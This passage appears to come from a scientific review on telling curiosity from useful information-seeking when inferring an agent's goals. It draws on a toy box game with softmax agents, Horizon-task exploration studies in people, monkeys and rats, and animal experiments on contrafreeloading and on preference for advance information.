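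Observers were right 60.1% of the time overall, with 67.2% for force and 53.4% for mass. They answered "force" too often, 1,001 times against 759, even though there were equal numbers of force and mass clips. With only two possible answers, that bias is enough to explain the whole gap. If observers had given the two answers equally often, they would have scored about 60% on each. The gap therefore doesn't support Droop and Bramley's conclusion that a search for the force was easier to identify.

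In written comments, observers said that players seemed to be testing force when they moved one ball gently towards another without touching it, or left the balls alone and waited. Players seemed to be testing mass when they crashed balls together or handled them one at a time. Some observers answered "mass" because they had seen no force test, but this reasoning works only when there are two possible answers.

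Observers also did better when the player searched well. They scored 66.4% on clips in which the player's actions had produced good evidence about the property being tested, and 54.3% on the rest. In the box-shaking study, observers could also tell what a player was trying to learn when the search failed, perhaps because a player who misjudges the number of coins still shakes the box in a way that suits counting.

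Observers also seem to have confused what the balls did with what the player wanted. When the player was testing mass and ball A was the heavier, 71% of answers were correct if the balls repelled each other, but only 33%, well below chance, if they attracted each other. Balls that drift together make it look as if the player is testing the force between them, even when the player is testing their mass. Each figure comes from only two clips, though, so quirks of those players may have contributed.

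### Unfamiliar agents and hidden purposes

In both the box and touchscreen studies, observers watched other adults do things they could easily imagine doing themselves. Someone who has shaken a present to guess what is in it knows what such a search feels like. The observers' scores may not hold for an agent with a different body, different senses or different gaps in its knowledge.

Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, studied a robot that also does unrelated things when people ask it to check the contents of a box. People saw this behaviour as curious. But they could form this impression of the robot's character without being able to say what the robot was trying to learn, or whether it was trying to learn anything.

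The volunteers in these studies also had no reason to hide what they were doing. Someone who wanted to count the coins in a box without being noticed could pretend to be shuffling them, and none of the experiments tested whether observers would detect the pretense.

Research on mime gives some idea of how hard it might be to tell learning from wanting. For *Who's the actor?*, Croom and Firestone (2025) filmed people stepping over a real box and people pretending to step over an imaginary one, among other pairs of real and pretended actions. Observers could generally tell which actions were real, but some were much easier to judge than others. Croom and Firestone suggest that people may be better at faking than earlier work implied.

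In *Pantomimed actions recruit intuitive knowledge about visuomotor feedback* (Croom and Firestone, 2026), observers succeeded with ordinary video even when a black bar covered the place where the object was or should have been. When stick figures with the same movements replaced the people, observers did no better than guessing. They seem to have needed to see how the person's body related to the surroundings, as well as how it moved.

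People sometimes suspect that an agent is acting for an audience. Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, found that participants made systematic judgements about what an agent wanted for others and what it wanted others to think of it. Their model, in which the agent benefits from changing observers' beliefs, predicted these judgements better than models based on surface features. The study dealt with whether agents appeared kind or hostile, and did not test agents that hide a search for information or pretend to search while pursuing something else.

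## Which experiments hold an agent's uncertainty fixed?

Someone who can only watch an agent has to guess how much it knew, but an experimenter can change what the agent knows, or how much that knowledge is worth to it, and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers have five main ways of doing this, and the box game illustrates what each can reveal.

### Five changes to the box game

Imagine four agents that all visit the window in 73% of rounds, each for a different reason:

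- One already knows what Box B holds. It enjoys the view from the window, which is worth 2 points to it.
- One does not know what B holds and looks so that it can take the better box.
- One is curious. Finding out what B holds is worth 2 points to it, but it takes Box A whatever it sees.
- One goes at random.

Agents still lose 1 point for the walk, and all except the random agent make softmax choices with α = 1. The experimenter can't tell these agents apart by counting visits, and so has to change the game.

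An experimenter could give the agent equal information about every option. In the original game, A's payoff is certain and B's is a gamble, so only B needs a window. Suppose instead that each box has its own window and holds either 10 or 0 points with equal chance. Looking through either window is worth 2.5 points to an agent that wants to choose well, so it should use both equally often. The agent that enjoys the view from B's window should still mostly use that one.

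The experimenter can also make the information useless by having the agent commit to a box before it decides whether to go to the window. The agent can still find out what B holds but can't act on it. An agent that looks only to help it choose should now visit in 27% of rounds, all because of softmax noise. The curious agent should visit as often as before, because it never used the answer.

Alternatively, a screen can show the agent what B holds just before it picks a box, whether or not it has been to the window. The agent is still just as unsure about B when it decides whether to walk, but it knows it will find out anyway, so neither the agent that wants to choose well nor the curious one has a reason to go.

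Telling the agent the answer at the start of the round should have the same effect on these four agents, but it removes the uncertainty instead of holding it fixed. The two versions would differ for an agent that dislikes not knowing, since only the early answer spares it the wait. Researchers can give animals the answer early by letting them see where the food is, and someone replaying an incident involving an AI agent can add the missing fact to its instructions.

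Finally, the experimenter can keep the uncertainty fixed and change what the outcome is worth. If every reward doubles while the penalty for walking stays at 1 point, looking is worth 4 points, and the agent that looks in order to choose should visit in 95% of rounds. If every reward halves, it should visit in 50%.

| Change to the game | Enjoys the view | Looks in order to choose | Curious | Visits at random |
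|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Both boxes are equally uncertain and each has a window | Mostly B's window | Both windows equally | Both windows equally | Both windows equally |
| The agent picks a box before it can look | 73% | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| A screen shows what B holds in any case | 73% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| The agent knows the answer from the start | 73% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
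| All payments double | 73% | 95% | 73% | 73% |

No single change to the experiment separates all four agents. The experimenter needs the version with two windows to tell an agent that likes the view from one that acts randomly. Telling a curious agent from a random one requires the screen or the early answer, and telling a curious agent from one that looks in order to choose requires early commitment or a change in payments.

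Real agents have mixed motives, but an experimenter can still measure how much each contributes. Suppose an agent visits the window in 95% of rounds when it doesn't know what B holds and in 73% when it does. By the softmax rule, a visit is worth 3 points more than going straight to the boxes when the agent doesn't know, and 1 point more when it does. The 2-point difference is the value of the information. The window itself is also worth 2 points, because the agent still gains 1 point from a visit after losing 1 to the walk.

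### Two slot machines and a known number of choices

Ordinary bandit experiments make this comparison difficult. People learn only about the options they choose, and they tend to choose the ones that give good rewards, so after a few rounds the option with the best rewards is usually also the one they know most about. Option B, for example, was both less familiar and apparently worse, so when the upper-confidence agent picked it, an observer could not tell whether the agent wanted information or was choosing erratically.

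Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, explain that some brain researchers had defined exploration as choosing the more informative option, and others as choosing the less valuable one. Both groups linked exploration to the same area at the front of the brain, but because the two kinds of choice usually coincide, researchers couldn't tell which kind the area was involved in.

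The Horizon task, introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), separates them. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* lists it among the three most commonly used tasks of its type. People play a series of short games, each with two new slot machines. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026), each machine gives between 1 and 100 points, varying around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine's average is always 40 or 60, and the other's differs from it by 4, 8, 12 or 20.

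In the first four turns of each game, the computer chooses which machine the player uses. In some games she tries each machine twice, and in the rest she tries one machine once and the other three times. She then makes either one or six free choices, and she knows from the start how many she will have.

The 2-2 games give the player equal information about both machines. The games with one free choice make new information useless, because the machines change before she can act on what she learns. Researchers concentrate on the first free choice because, up to that point, long and short games differ only in how many choices remain, and the forced turns ensure that the better-paying machine is no more likely to be the familiar one. Zajkowski and colleagues found that players soon began to favour the machines that paid well, which restored the usual link between payment and familiarity.

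Researchers calculate two measures from this choice. In the 1-3 games, they count how often people pick the machine they have seen only once, and the increase from short to long games measures directed exploration. In the 2-2 games, they count how often people pick the machine that has paid less so far, and the corresponding increase measures random exploration. Someone who wanted information for its own sake might favour the less familiar machine in both short and long games, and this preference would cancel out in the comparison.

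They also fit a model to the choices. Leaving out any preference for the left or right machine, the chance of choosing the less familiar machine in a 1-3 game is:

```
P(less familiar machine) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(ΔR + A) / σ ))
```

Here ΔR is the less familiar machine's average reward minus the other machine's, A is an information bonus measured in points, and σ is the amount of noise in the choice. Suppose the less familiar machine's average is 5 points lower and σ is 10. A player with no information bonus picks it 38% of the time, while one with a bonus of 5 points picks it 50% of the time. Doubling the noise would also make the player without a bonus pick it more often, 44% of the time. But when the less familiar machine's average is 5 points higher, doubling the noise makes that player pick it less often, 56% of the time instead of 62%. Over a balanced set of games, the effects of noise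 therefore cancel out, while the bonus still makes players choose the less familiar machine more often.

The two kinds of exploration also look different on a graph of people's choices against the difference in payouts. A larger information bonus shifts the curve sideways, and more noise flattens it. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports both changes in long games.

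### How much people explore

Wilson and colleagues found that people sought more information and chose more randomly when they had six choices to come. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, give figures for 82 students:

| First free choice | One choice to make | Six choices to make |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the machine that has paid less (2-2 games) | 28.8% | 35.5% |
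| Picks the less familiar machine (1-3 games) | 51.5% | 54.9% |

The increase in random exploration was statistically significant, but the increase in directed exploration was not (p = 0.084). Wang and Wilson found clear increases in both among 65 people, so the effect on directed exploration is probably real but modest. It also poorly predicts what individuals do, since only 47 of the 82 students picked the less familiar machine more often in long games, and about 41 would have done so by chance.

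The students wanted points just as much in the long games as in the short ones, but in the long games they were more willing to take the machine that looked worse. From the first row of the table, an observer who used softmax with a fixed α would wrongly infer that their preference for the better-paying machine was roughly a third weaker in the long games.

Zajkowski and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of exploration depend on the same part of the brain. They used magnetic pulses to inhibit an area at the front right of the brain in 25 people. In long games, people chose the less familiar machine less often after these pulses than after pulses to a control site. The pulses had no such effect in short games, and no detectable effect on random exploration. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a small effect on random exploration. Still, the result suggests that the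 two measures reflect at least partly separate processes.

### Optimists and gamblers

People may pick an unfamiliar machine for reasons other than learning about it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* notes that some people are drawn to uncertain options and others avoid them, and that researchers can control for this by using short games.

Optimism can produce the same choices as information-seeking. Suppose a player expects any new machine to pay 60 points and gives that expectation as much weight as one payout. Both machines have paid an average of 50. She will estimate 55 points for the machine she has seen once and 52.5 for the one she has seen three times, because three payouts correct her optimism more than one does. She therefore prefers the less familiar machine by 2.5 points without wanting to learn anything. For this reason, an increase in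 optimism was hard to tell from an increase in the information bonus in the model used by Zajkowski and colleagues, though the difference in bonus between long and short games did not have this problem.

*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* found evidence of this third process in a version of the task where people lose points instead of winning them. Participants tended to choose the more uncertain option overall, and the best explanation was that they were optimistic about losses and pessimistic about gains. An observer who saw only long games could have mistaken part of this optimism for information-seeking.

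A drawback of subtracting the short games is that the difference can shrink when behaviour in the short games changes. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues compared people's exploration with how strongly they preferred a small sum of money now to a larger one later. In theory, impatient people should explore less, and they did show less directed exploration. But this relationship seemed to come mainly from the short games, where impatient people were more drawn to the uncertain machine. In the long games, they did not clearly seek less information than others.

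The subtraction also assumes that the length of the game changes only how useful information is. *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2024) suggests that people may take more risks when they know they have more choices to come. If so, a player could pick the less familiar machine more often in long games because a bad result seems less final.

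### Showing the result of the option not chosen

Nussenbaum and Daw tried to remove the reason for exploring while keeping the game long. In their experiment, 163 adults chose between two trees to get the largest apples. After being made to pick one tree three times and the other once, they made either one or four free choices. In half the games, they saw only the apple they had picked. In the rest, they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree, so they received the same information whichever tree they chose.

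The researchers expected people to explore more in long games only when they saw a single apple. People chose the less familiar tree less often when they saw both apples, but they still chose it more often in long games than in short ones (p = 0.003). This difference was not significantly smaller than when they saw only one apple.

One possible reason is that people learned less from the apple they had not picked. On average, it influenced their later choices about 77% as much as the apple they had picked, so they still learned more about the less familiar tree by choosing it. The people who learned most from the unchosen apple also showed the largest difference in information-seeking between the two kinds of game. This correlation supports the explanation but can't establish it, and Nussenbaum and Daw call their evidence preliminary. People may also have followed a rule of thumb, such as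 trying the unfamiliar tree whenever a game is long.

The box game shows how this could mislead an observer. Suppose a screen always shows the agent what B holds, but the agent thinks the screen is right only 80% of the time. The agent can expect 7 points if it relies on the screen and 8 if it looks through the window. Looking still adds 1 point, which exactly offsets the point lost by walking there, so the agent visits the window in 50% of rounds instead of 27%. An observer who assumes the agent trusts the screen would conclude that it gets 1 point of enjoyment from being at the window.

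In *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with three monkeys that worked for drops of juice. Before each game, the monkeys saw four sample results from the two options, shown as bars of different lengths. They then made either one choice or four. In some sessions they saw only the result of the option they chose, and in others they saw both results.

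When the monkeys saw only their own result, they relied less on the expected amount of juice in long games than in short ones (p = 0.016). When they saw both results, the length of the game made no detectable difference (p = 0.66). Jahn and colleagues conclude that the extra feedback abolished strategic exploration, meaning exploration that occurs only when it is useful later. A significant result in one condition and none in the other is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two, and the study had only three monkeys. However, the monkeys also relied more on expected juice overall when they saw both results, and they used the results of unchosen options to guide later choices.

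These findings do not directly contradict those from people. Nussenbaum and Daw measured how often people chose the less familiar option, whereas the monkeys changed how closely they followed expected reward. The monkeys explored by choosing less predictably. They generally avoided the more uncertain option, and neither the length of the game nor the extra feedback detectably changed this.

Random exploration can therefore depend on whether there is anything useful to learn. The random agent in the box game visits the window in 73% of rounds whether or not the information there is useful, but a real agent may choose more randomly when information is valuable. If its visits fall after the experimenter makes the information useless, the observer can infer that usefulness affected the agent's choices, but not that the agent went to the window to look.

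### Rats that explored less in longer games

*The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions in rodents*, by Wang, Gerken and colleagues, adapts the Horizon task for rats. A rat ran across a round arena 1.5 metres wide to feeders that gave sugar water. In each game, two feeders each gave a fixed amount, from 0 to 5 drops. A blinking light usually guided the rat to one of them for the first one or three visits, and then the rat could choose freely between them.

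The rats sensibly tried the other feeder more often after finding nothing at the first (95% of the time) than after finding 5 drops (28%). The visits after finding 5 drops could not have yielded a better result, so they probably reflect noise, an interest in novelty, or a failure to realise that 5 was the maximum.

People playing a similar game on a computer tried the unfamiliar option more often when they had more choices left to make. The rats showed no clear effect when they played short and long games on different days. When four rats played both kinds in the same session, they tried the unfamiliar feeder less often in long games, the opposite of what people did. The evidence for this decrease was weakest after three guided visits, when its estimated probability under the model was only 76%.

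Longer games should encourage exploration. Suppose a rat knows that one feeder gives 3 drops and that the other gives a fixed number of drops, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. With one choice left, the rat should take the 3 drops, since the other feeder averages 2.5. With six choices left, using only the first feeder would earn 18 drops, while trying the other once and then using the better one would average 20.

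Wang and colleagues suggest that the rats may have had less reason to explore right away in a long game. In the same example, a rat that takes the 3 drops once more before trying the other feeder can still expect 19.5 drops, only half a drop less than if it had tried the other feeder immediately. Because the researchers measured exploration on the first free choice, a rat that planned to explore later would have seemed less interested in exploring.

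Alternatively, the rats may have treated a series of short games as a world that kept changing. To test this, the researchers made every feeder give a random amount on each visit, so there was nothing to learn. The rats explored more, but their choices also became noisier, which had not happened when the length of the game changed. An unpredictable world therefore does not fully explain the original result. Wang and colleagues also suggest that running to an unknown feeder takes more effort than pressing a key, so rats may settle for a feeder that is good enough. That could explain why rats explored less than people did, but not why they explored less in longer games.

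An observer who expected rats to respond as people do could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Exploring less as information becomes more useful looks like a preference for familiar feeders, or like curiosity with no practical purpose. It could also come from an agent that uses information but decides when to seek it in its own way.

### Playing the same game twice

Choices can look random when their cause is missing from the records, as when a hospital's data set leaves out blood pressure. To find out how much seemingly random exploration has a missing cause like this, Wang and Wilson had people play the same games twice, with the same forced choices and payouts. The repeat came several minutes later, and nobody told the players about it. If a player's apparent randomness comes entirely from her reaction to what she has seen, she should make the same choice both times. If it comes entirely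 from chance and she picks the lower-paying machine 30% of the time, her two choices should differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

The 65 players fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the variability was a consistent response to what people saw in the game, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%. In tests on simulated players, their method underestimated this consistent part by about a third, so the true share may be higher. One such response would be to give extra weight to the latest payout. A player who did this would make the same choice in both versions of a game, but a model that uses only the average payout would treat that choice as noise.

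At most, the other 86% is truly random. Some of it may come from reactions to earlier games, differences in where people looked, or even fidgeting. A repeated game has the same contents, but the player's state of mind may have changed.

Both parts grew by a similar proportion when people had six choices left. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may give less weight to reward in long games, which would give everything else that affects their choices more influence. Jahn and colleagues saw something similar in monkeys.

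### When the experiment changes the agent

Forced choices let the experimenter control what an agent knows, but they may also change how it behaves afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared rats that a light had guided to the first feeder with rats that had chosen it themselves. The guided rats were more likely to try the other feeder next, regardless of what the first had given them or how long the game was.

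Some of this difference may arise because a rat that picks its own feeder may pick one where it found more sugar in earlier games, and then have less reason to leave. Whatever the cause, an observer who ignored the difference would overestimate how much rats explore when nobody guides them. The comparison between short and long games is safer, because both start with the same number of guided visits.

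Experimenters can avoid forced choices by showing the agent some results before it acts, as Jahn and colleagues did. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* did the same in an apple-picking game. When people had six apples to pick instead of one, they chose less familiar options first, even though these had a lower expected value. The effect of longer games on people therefore does not depend on forced first choices.

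Extra feedback can also change what people try to achieve. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that showing people what they would have earned from another choice made them much worse at choosing what paid best in the long run. They concluded that this information drew attention to how much better the short-term option looked in the moment. An observer who saw people choose quick rewards after receiving full feedback might think they no longer needed to explore, when they had overlooked a better long-term plan.

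Changing the rewards can affect how randomly people choose as well as the value of information. In the human version of the rat experiment, rewards ranged from 1 to 5 points, and the length of the game had no detectable effect on how randomly people chose. When rewards ranged from 1 to 100, people chose more randomly in longer games. A researcher who used only the smaller range could have concluded that people do not adjust their randomness to the length of the game.

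Telling an agent the answer removes its uncertainty only if the agent believes it. Someone who doubts the experimenter may still go to the window to check, and the observer could mistake this for enjoyment of the view. In the box game, the experimenter can test for doubt by telling the agent that B is full and not letting it look. The agent should take B if it believes the message and A if it thinks the message is no better than a guess.

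## How can curiosity be told from seeking information for use?

A curious agent's search shows that it wants to know something, but not that it likes the place where it looks. If someone moved the window in the box game, both the curious agent and the agent that looks in order to choose a box would go to the window's new location. Telling them apart therefore requires finding out whether the agent has a use for what it learns.

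It is hard to tell whether an animal is curious or seeking information for use, because researchers cannot explain to it that a fact will never be useful. A starling, for example, may seek seemingly useless information in case it matters later. Psychologists have studied this kind of search since the 1960s and have tested several explanations against each other.

### Working for food that is free

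In a typical experiment, an animal can eat from an open dish or work for the same food nearby, such as by pressing a lever or digging in sand. Many animals work for at least some of their food, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists about twenty species that do it, from rats and pigs to giraffes and Siamese fighting fish. An observer who assumes that animals want food and avoid effort can't explain this, and might conclude that a rat presses the lever because it likes doing so.

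One explanation for why animals work for food when free food is available is that they need to forage. A bird that evolved to probe the ground may find probing satisfying whatever it turns up. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes another explanation, that animals need to control their surroundings, so completing a task is a reward in itself. A more mundane explanation is that an action that has often led to food may become attractive through training, or the animal may be wary of a dish it hasn't seen before.

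Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argued that the animal is seeking information. It works at the poorer source to keep its estimate of that source up to date, because it may unpredictably become the best place to feed.

Suppose an animal eats from a full dish with two patches of sand nearby. One patch yields 6 pieces of food a day and the other 2, but the animal doesn't know which is which. If the dish fails, an animal that has already dug in both patches can go straight to the better one and get 6 pieces, while one that hasn't must pick at random and gets 4 on average. Digging beforehand therefore gains the animal an average of 2 pieces on the day the dish fails. If the effort of digging is equivalent to a tenth of a piece, digging is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 5%.

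In a laboratory the dish never fails, but the animal cannot know that. An observer who knows it will calculate that the digging has no value and may mistake the animal's caution for curiosity.

Inglis and colleagues' argument is also compatible with real curiosity. They explain why contrafreeloading would help an animal in the wild, but the animal doesn't have to understand the benefit. Natural selection could have given it a taste for checking, much as programmers sometimes reward a learning program for reaching unfamiliar states. An animal with such a taste would keep checking even after it had every reason to trust the dish.

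### Hidden food and visible food

If animals work to find something out, they should stop when they can see the answer without working. Forkman (1996), in *The foraging behaviour of Mongolian gerbils*, tested this in four experiments that each offered gerbils an easy source of seeds and a laborious one.

In two of the experiments, the gerbils could see all the food. They chose seeds without husks over seeds with husks, and seeds in a bowl over seeds glued to a stick. In the other two, they preferred the food that took more work to get, which they could not see until they worked for it. They chose seeds hidden under lids over seeds in a bowl, and seeds on a camouflaging surface over seeds on a surface where they were easy to see.

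A general need to work for food doesn't explain why the preference reversed. But the kind of work changed along with whether the food was visible, so the gerbils might just prefer lifting lids to stripping husks.

Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in starlings*, kept the work of searching for food the same and varied whether the birds could see where they had to search. They gave eight wild-caught starlings one dish of turkey crumbs and another with 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand. A thin plastic sheet covered the second dish, and the birds had to pierce it and probe the sand. For four days the sheet was transparent for half the birds and opaque for the rest, and then the groups swapped.

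The starlings ate more from the free dish when the sheet was transparent and more from the sand when it was opaque. Both differences were statistically significant. The birds had shown no preference for either kind of sheet during training, and a separate test found no sign that they could smell which dish held food.

This is good evidence against the idea that the birds simply like probing, since both sheets required the same probing, but weaker evidence against the idea that they like searching. A bird that enjoys hunting for hidden food has nothing to hunt for when it can see the crumbs, so it would behave the same way as a bird that wants to know what the sand contains.

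In training, the birds ate equally from an opaque dish and a transparent one holding the same mixture, although a bird looking for information should have spent more time on the dish it couldn't see into. Bean and colleagues suggest that information was worth little at that stage because the two dishes were equally good. They were less sure why the birds kept working through four days of the main experiment with the same mixture. Eating changes what is left in the sand, but the birds would have had to notice a change of less than a gram in a dish of 450 grams.

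### What the starlings had learned

Bean and colleagues then tested whether the work had taught the birds anything. Twelve other starlings had an hour a day with four dishes with different coloured rims. One dish held pure crumbs, one was a quarter food, one an eighth food, and one held only sand. After three days, the researchers removed the dish of pure crumbs and filled the other three with plain sand, so the birds could rely only on memory.

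Nine of the 12 birds went first to the dish that had been one-quarter food, compared with about four expected by chance. In a repeat, nine of 11 did so. The birds had therefore learned which dish was second best, which they would need to know if the best one disappeared.

The share of food a bird had taken from the sand, which ranged from none to all, made surprisingly little difference to whether it chose correctly. In the first session, birds that chose correctly had taken an average of 51% of their food from the sand, compared with 34% for those that chose wrongly, but only three birds chose wrongly and the difference was not significant. When the researchers withheld food for eight hours beforehand, the birds ate much less from the sand, yet 9 of 12 chose correctly the next day. Without the fast, 7 of the 10 birds that made a choice chose correctly.

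A few mouthfuls may be enough to learn what a dish contains, in which case seeking information explains those mouthfuls but not the rest of the meal. Other possibilities, according to Bean and colleagues, are that a bird could have learned by sifting the sand without eating, which the study's measure missed, and that a wrong first choice did the birds so little harm that the test may not have shown how much they knew. They also point out that animals can gain information from an activity without doing it for that reason.

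The information account fits almost any result of an experiment that varies how predictable the food is. Bean and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which gerbils worked less when the quality of the food sources varied a lot from session to session. Forkman's explanation was that information about such sources soon goes out of date. If the gerbils had instead worked less when the sources stayed the same, the explanation could have been that they had nothing left to learn. Both statements are true, and information is most useful somewhere between the two extremes, so a researcher would have to say in advance where that point lies.

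### Animals that prefer the free food

Some species show little interest in working for their meals.

| Animals | Free food | Food that takes work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 pet cats | On a tray | In a puzzle that cats empty with a paw | No cat ate more from the puzzle, and 8 ate less than a tenth of the food in it |
| 38 pet dogs | On a tray | In the folds of a fabric mat | 1 dog usually went to the mat first, and 22 usually went to the tray |
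| 8 kea | In an open cup | In a cup with a lid | Each bird chose the lid 39% to 50% of the time |

The cat study is Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*. The puzzle had a translucent cover and several compartments that faced upwards, so the cats could probably see much of the food. If so, they were like the starlings with the transparent sheet, and their indifference is not evidence against the information account.

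The dogs are a harder case, because the mat did hide the food. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, suggest that pets have little reason to look for new food sources when their owners reliably feed them. But in their videos, all 38 dogs at some point left the tray while it still held food, visited the mat and came back, about once a meal on average. An animal that only wanted to keep its estimate of the mat up to date would do the same, and would still count as preferring the tray.

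Researchers often require an animal to earn at least half its food by working before they say it prefers to work. Bean and colleagues call this 50% threshold rather arbitrary. It also fits the information account poorly, because a brief check can be enough to gain information. Species lists based on different measures are hard to compare. For example, Rothkoff and colleagues list kea among the animals that prefer to work, but the kea in the table chose the lidded cup slightly less often than chance when both cups held the same food.

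Kea are parrots with a reputation for playfulness. In *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots*, Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022) suspected that birds work for food when the work feels like play. Given two empty cups, all eight kea chose the one with a lid at least half the time, though only two showed a clear preference. One bird, Bruce, took the lid off 18 times when the same food was available in an open cup, and left the food uneaten 13 times. The kea were much less interested in cracking nuts and chose a walnut in its shell over a shelled one in only 13 of 160 trials. An observer who saw only the lid-pulling might think Bruce was seeking information, but a bird doing it for fun would look the same.

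### News that comes too late to use

An animal that works for food it could get for free (contrafreeloading) may still be gathering information to use later. Researchers can come closer to ruling this out by offering information only after the animal has made its choice, while it waits for a reward it can no longer affect.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether two thirsty macaques would seek information that could not get them more water. A monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and a few seconds later received a large or a small drink of water, with equal chance whichever target it had picked. One target was followed by a symbol that showed how large the drink would be, and the other by a symbol unrelated to the drink's size. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative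 target about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that early information let the monkeys get their mouths ready for the water and so enjoy it more. Both targets now led to an informative symbol well before the drink, and the monkeys could choose only whether to learn the answer at once or slightly later. Both still preferred to learn at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys changed targets, so they had been following the information and not a favourite colour.

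Monkeys will also give up some of their reward for such news. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, one monkey gave up juice worth 16% of the average reward to know in advance what it would get. People doing a similar task for money gave up 17% on average. An observer needs figures like these because they measure how much of a search comes from wanting to know.

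### Wanting to know, or wanting good news

A monkey could choose the informative target without caring about knowledge. The symbol for a large drink always comes before a large drink, so it may become pleasant in itself. Suppose seeing it is worth 3 points to the monkey, and seeing the symbol for a small drink is worth -1. The informative target is then worth an average of 1 point more than a target whose symbols mean nothing. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded brain cells that responded both to expected water and to expected information, but acknowledge that their study doesn't show why the monkeys valued the information.

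*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a later experiment in which monkeys preferred a target that was always informative to one that was informative half the time, and preferred the second to one that was never informative. This is consistent with wanting to know, but also with enjoying the anticipation of a reward that is certain to come, which is the explanation the paper develops.

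Wanting to know and wanting good news should lead to different behavior when one of the signals is missing. In an experiment with two outcomes, an animal that wants to know should be satisfied with a signal for either one, since the absence of that signal indicates the other outcome. An animal that wants good news should lose interest if only the bad news has a signal.

In *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) gave 24 rats a choice between two levers. Each lever led to food half the time after a ten-second wait. Both produced sounds, but only one lever's sounds revealed whether food would come.

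| Sounds after the informative lever | How often rats chose that lever by the end |
|---|---|
| One for food and one for no food | 99.8% |
| One for food, silence for no food | 98.8% |
| Silence for food, one for no food | 90% |

The rats in the last row chose the informative lever even though it never gave them a sound that meant food. They took longer to develop the preference, which wouldn't happen if good and bad news were equally attractive. But they put their heads into the food tray more during silences that came before food than during the sound for no food. They evidently knew that the silence meant food, so the silence itself may have become good news.

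Other animals respond differently to advance information. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which pigeons did not seek a signal that indicated only bad outcomes. Goldfish don't seem to want advance information at all. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), eight fish each made more than 500 choices over 30 days and developed no preference for the informative option. They had learned what the signals meant, since they waited by the feeder when food was coming and swam away when it wasn't.

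The goldfish result would be a problem for the good-news account if certain food were especially good news to these fish, but apparently it wasn't. When they could choose between the signals themselves, they picked the one for certain food over one for a 50% chance only 46% of the time. Fish learn to associate signals with food much as birds and mammals do, so if that were enough to make an animal choose the informative option, goldfish should choose it too. The study doesn't show what a fish would do if certain food were also especially good news to it.

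### A rule that misfires in the laboratory

Starlings and pigeons will give up a much larger share of their reward for information than the monkey did. According to the review by Ajuwon and colleagues, both species prefer an informative option even when it yields food only a fifth as often as the alternative. The starlings chose a 10% chance of food over a 50% chance. When they could choose directly between signals, they took the ones that predicted more food, which shows that they had understood them.

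The researchers who ran the starling experiment replied that the choice looks foolish only because the birds can't act on the information. A wild predator that learns its prey will escape gives up the chase and looks elsewhere, so it doesn't spend time waiting for food that won't come. Birds would then have faced no selection pressure to count such waiting against an option.

Over ten choices with ten-second waits, the informative option yields one piece of food. If the bird ignores the nine waits that follow bad news, it counts only 10 seconds of waiting for that piece. The other option yields five pieces, but the bird is uncertain during every wait and counts all 100 seconds, or 20 seconds per piece. The informative option therefore seems twice as good, and it would still seem so if it yielded food even less often, because the bird wouldn't count the additional waits without food.

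This account predicts that the preference will vanish if the signal comes only at the end of the wait. It did, and the starlings then almost always chose the option that rewarded them more often. However, a curious bird would do the same, since the informative option no longer reduces its uncertainty during the wait.

The amount of food an animal will give up for information is a better guide. A bird that ignores time spent waiting after bad news should choose the informative option however rarely it yields food, whereas an animal that values information for its own sake should stop choosing it once it loses too much food. The starlings at 10% behaved more like the bird that ignores waiting time. Rats will give up at least a fifth of their possible food for information but stop when the loss becomes very large, which the original version of the model couldn't explain. That looks more like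 valuing information for its own sake, though rats may also dislike the signal for no food more than birds do.

The goal an observer should infer depends on which explanation is right. If the starling is following a misfiring rule, it wants food and misjudges how to get it, and has no goal of knowing anything. If evolution instead gave it a taste for information, then knowing is one of its goals, even though the taste evolved because information is usually useful. Both explanations are consistent with the preference having evolved where information was usable.

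Ajuwon and colleagues suggest looking for animals that seek many kinds of information, including some unrelated to food, since a starling that only misjudges waiting times should have no interest in information unrelated to food. They consider the evidence for curiosity strongest in rhesus macaques. In experiments they review, monkeys preferred to look at new images when this brought no extra reward, and spent days working on mechanical puzzles without reward. Macaques have also shown interest in what they would have received from an option they didn't choose.

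### Looking into tubes
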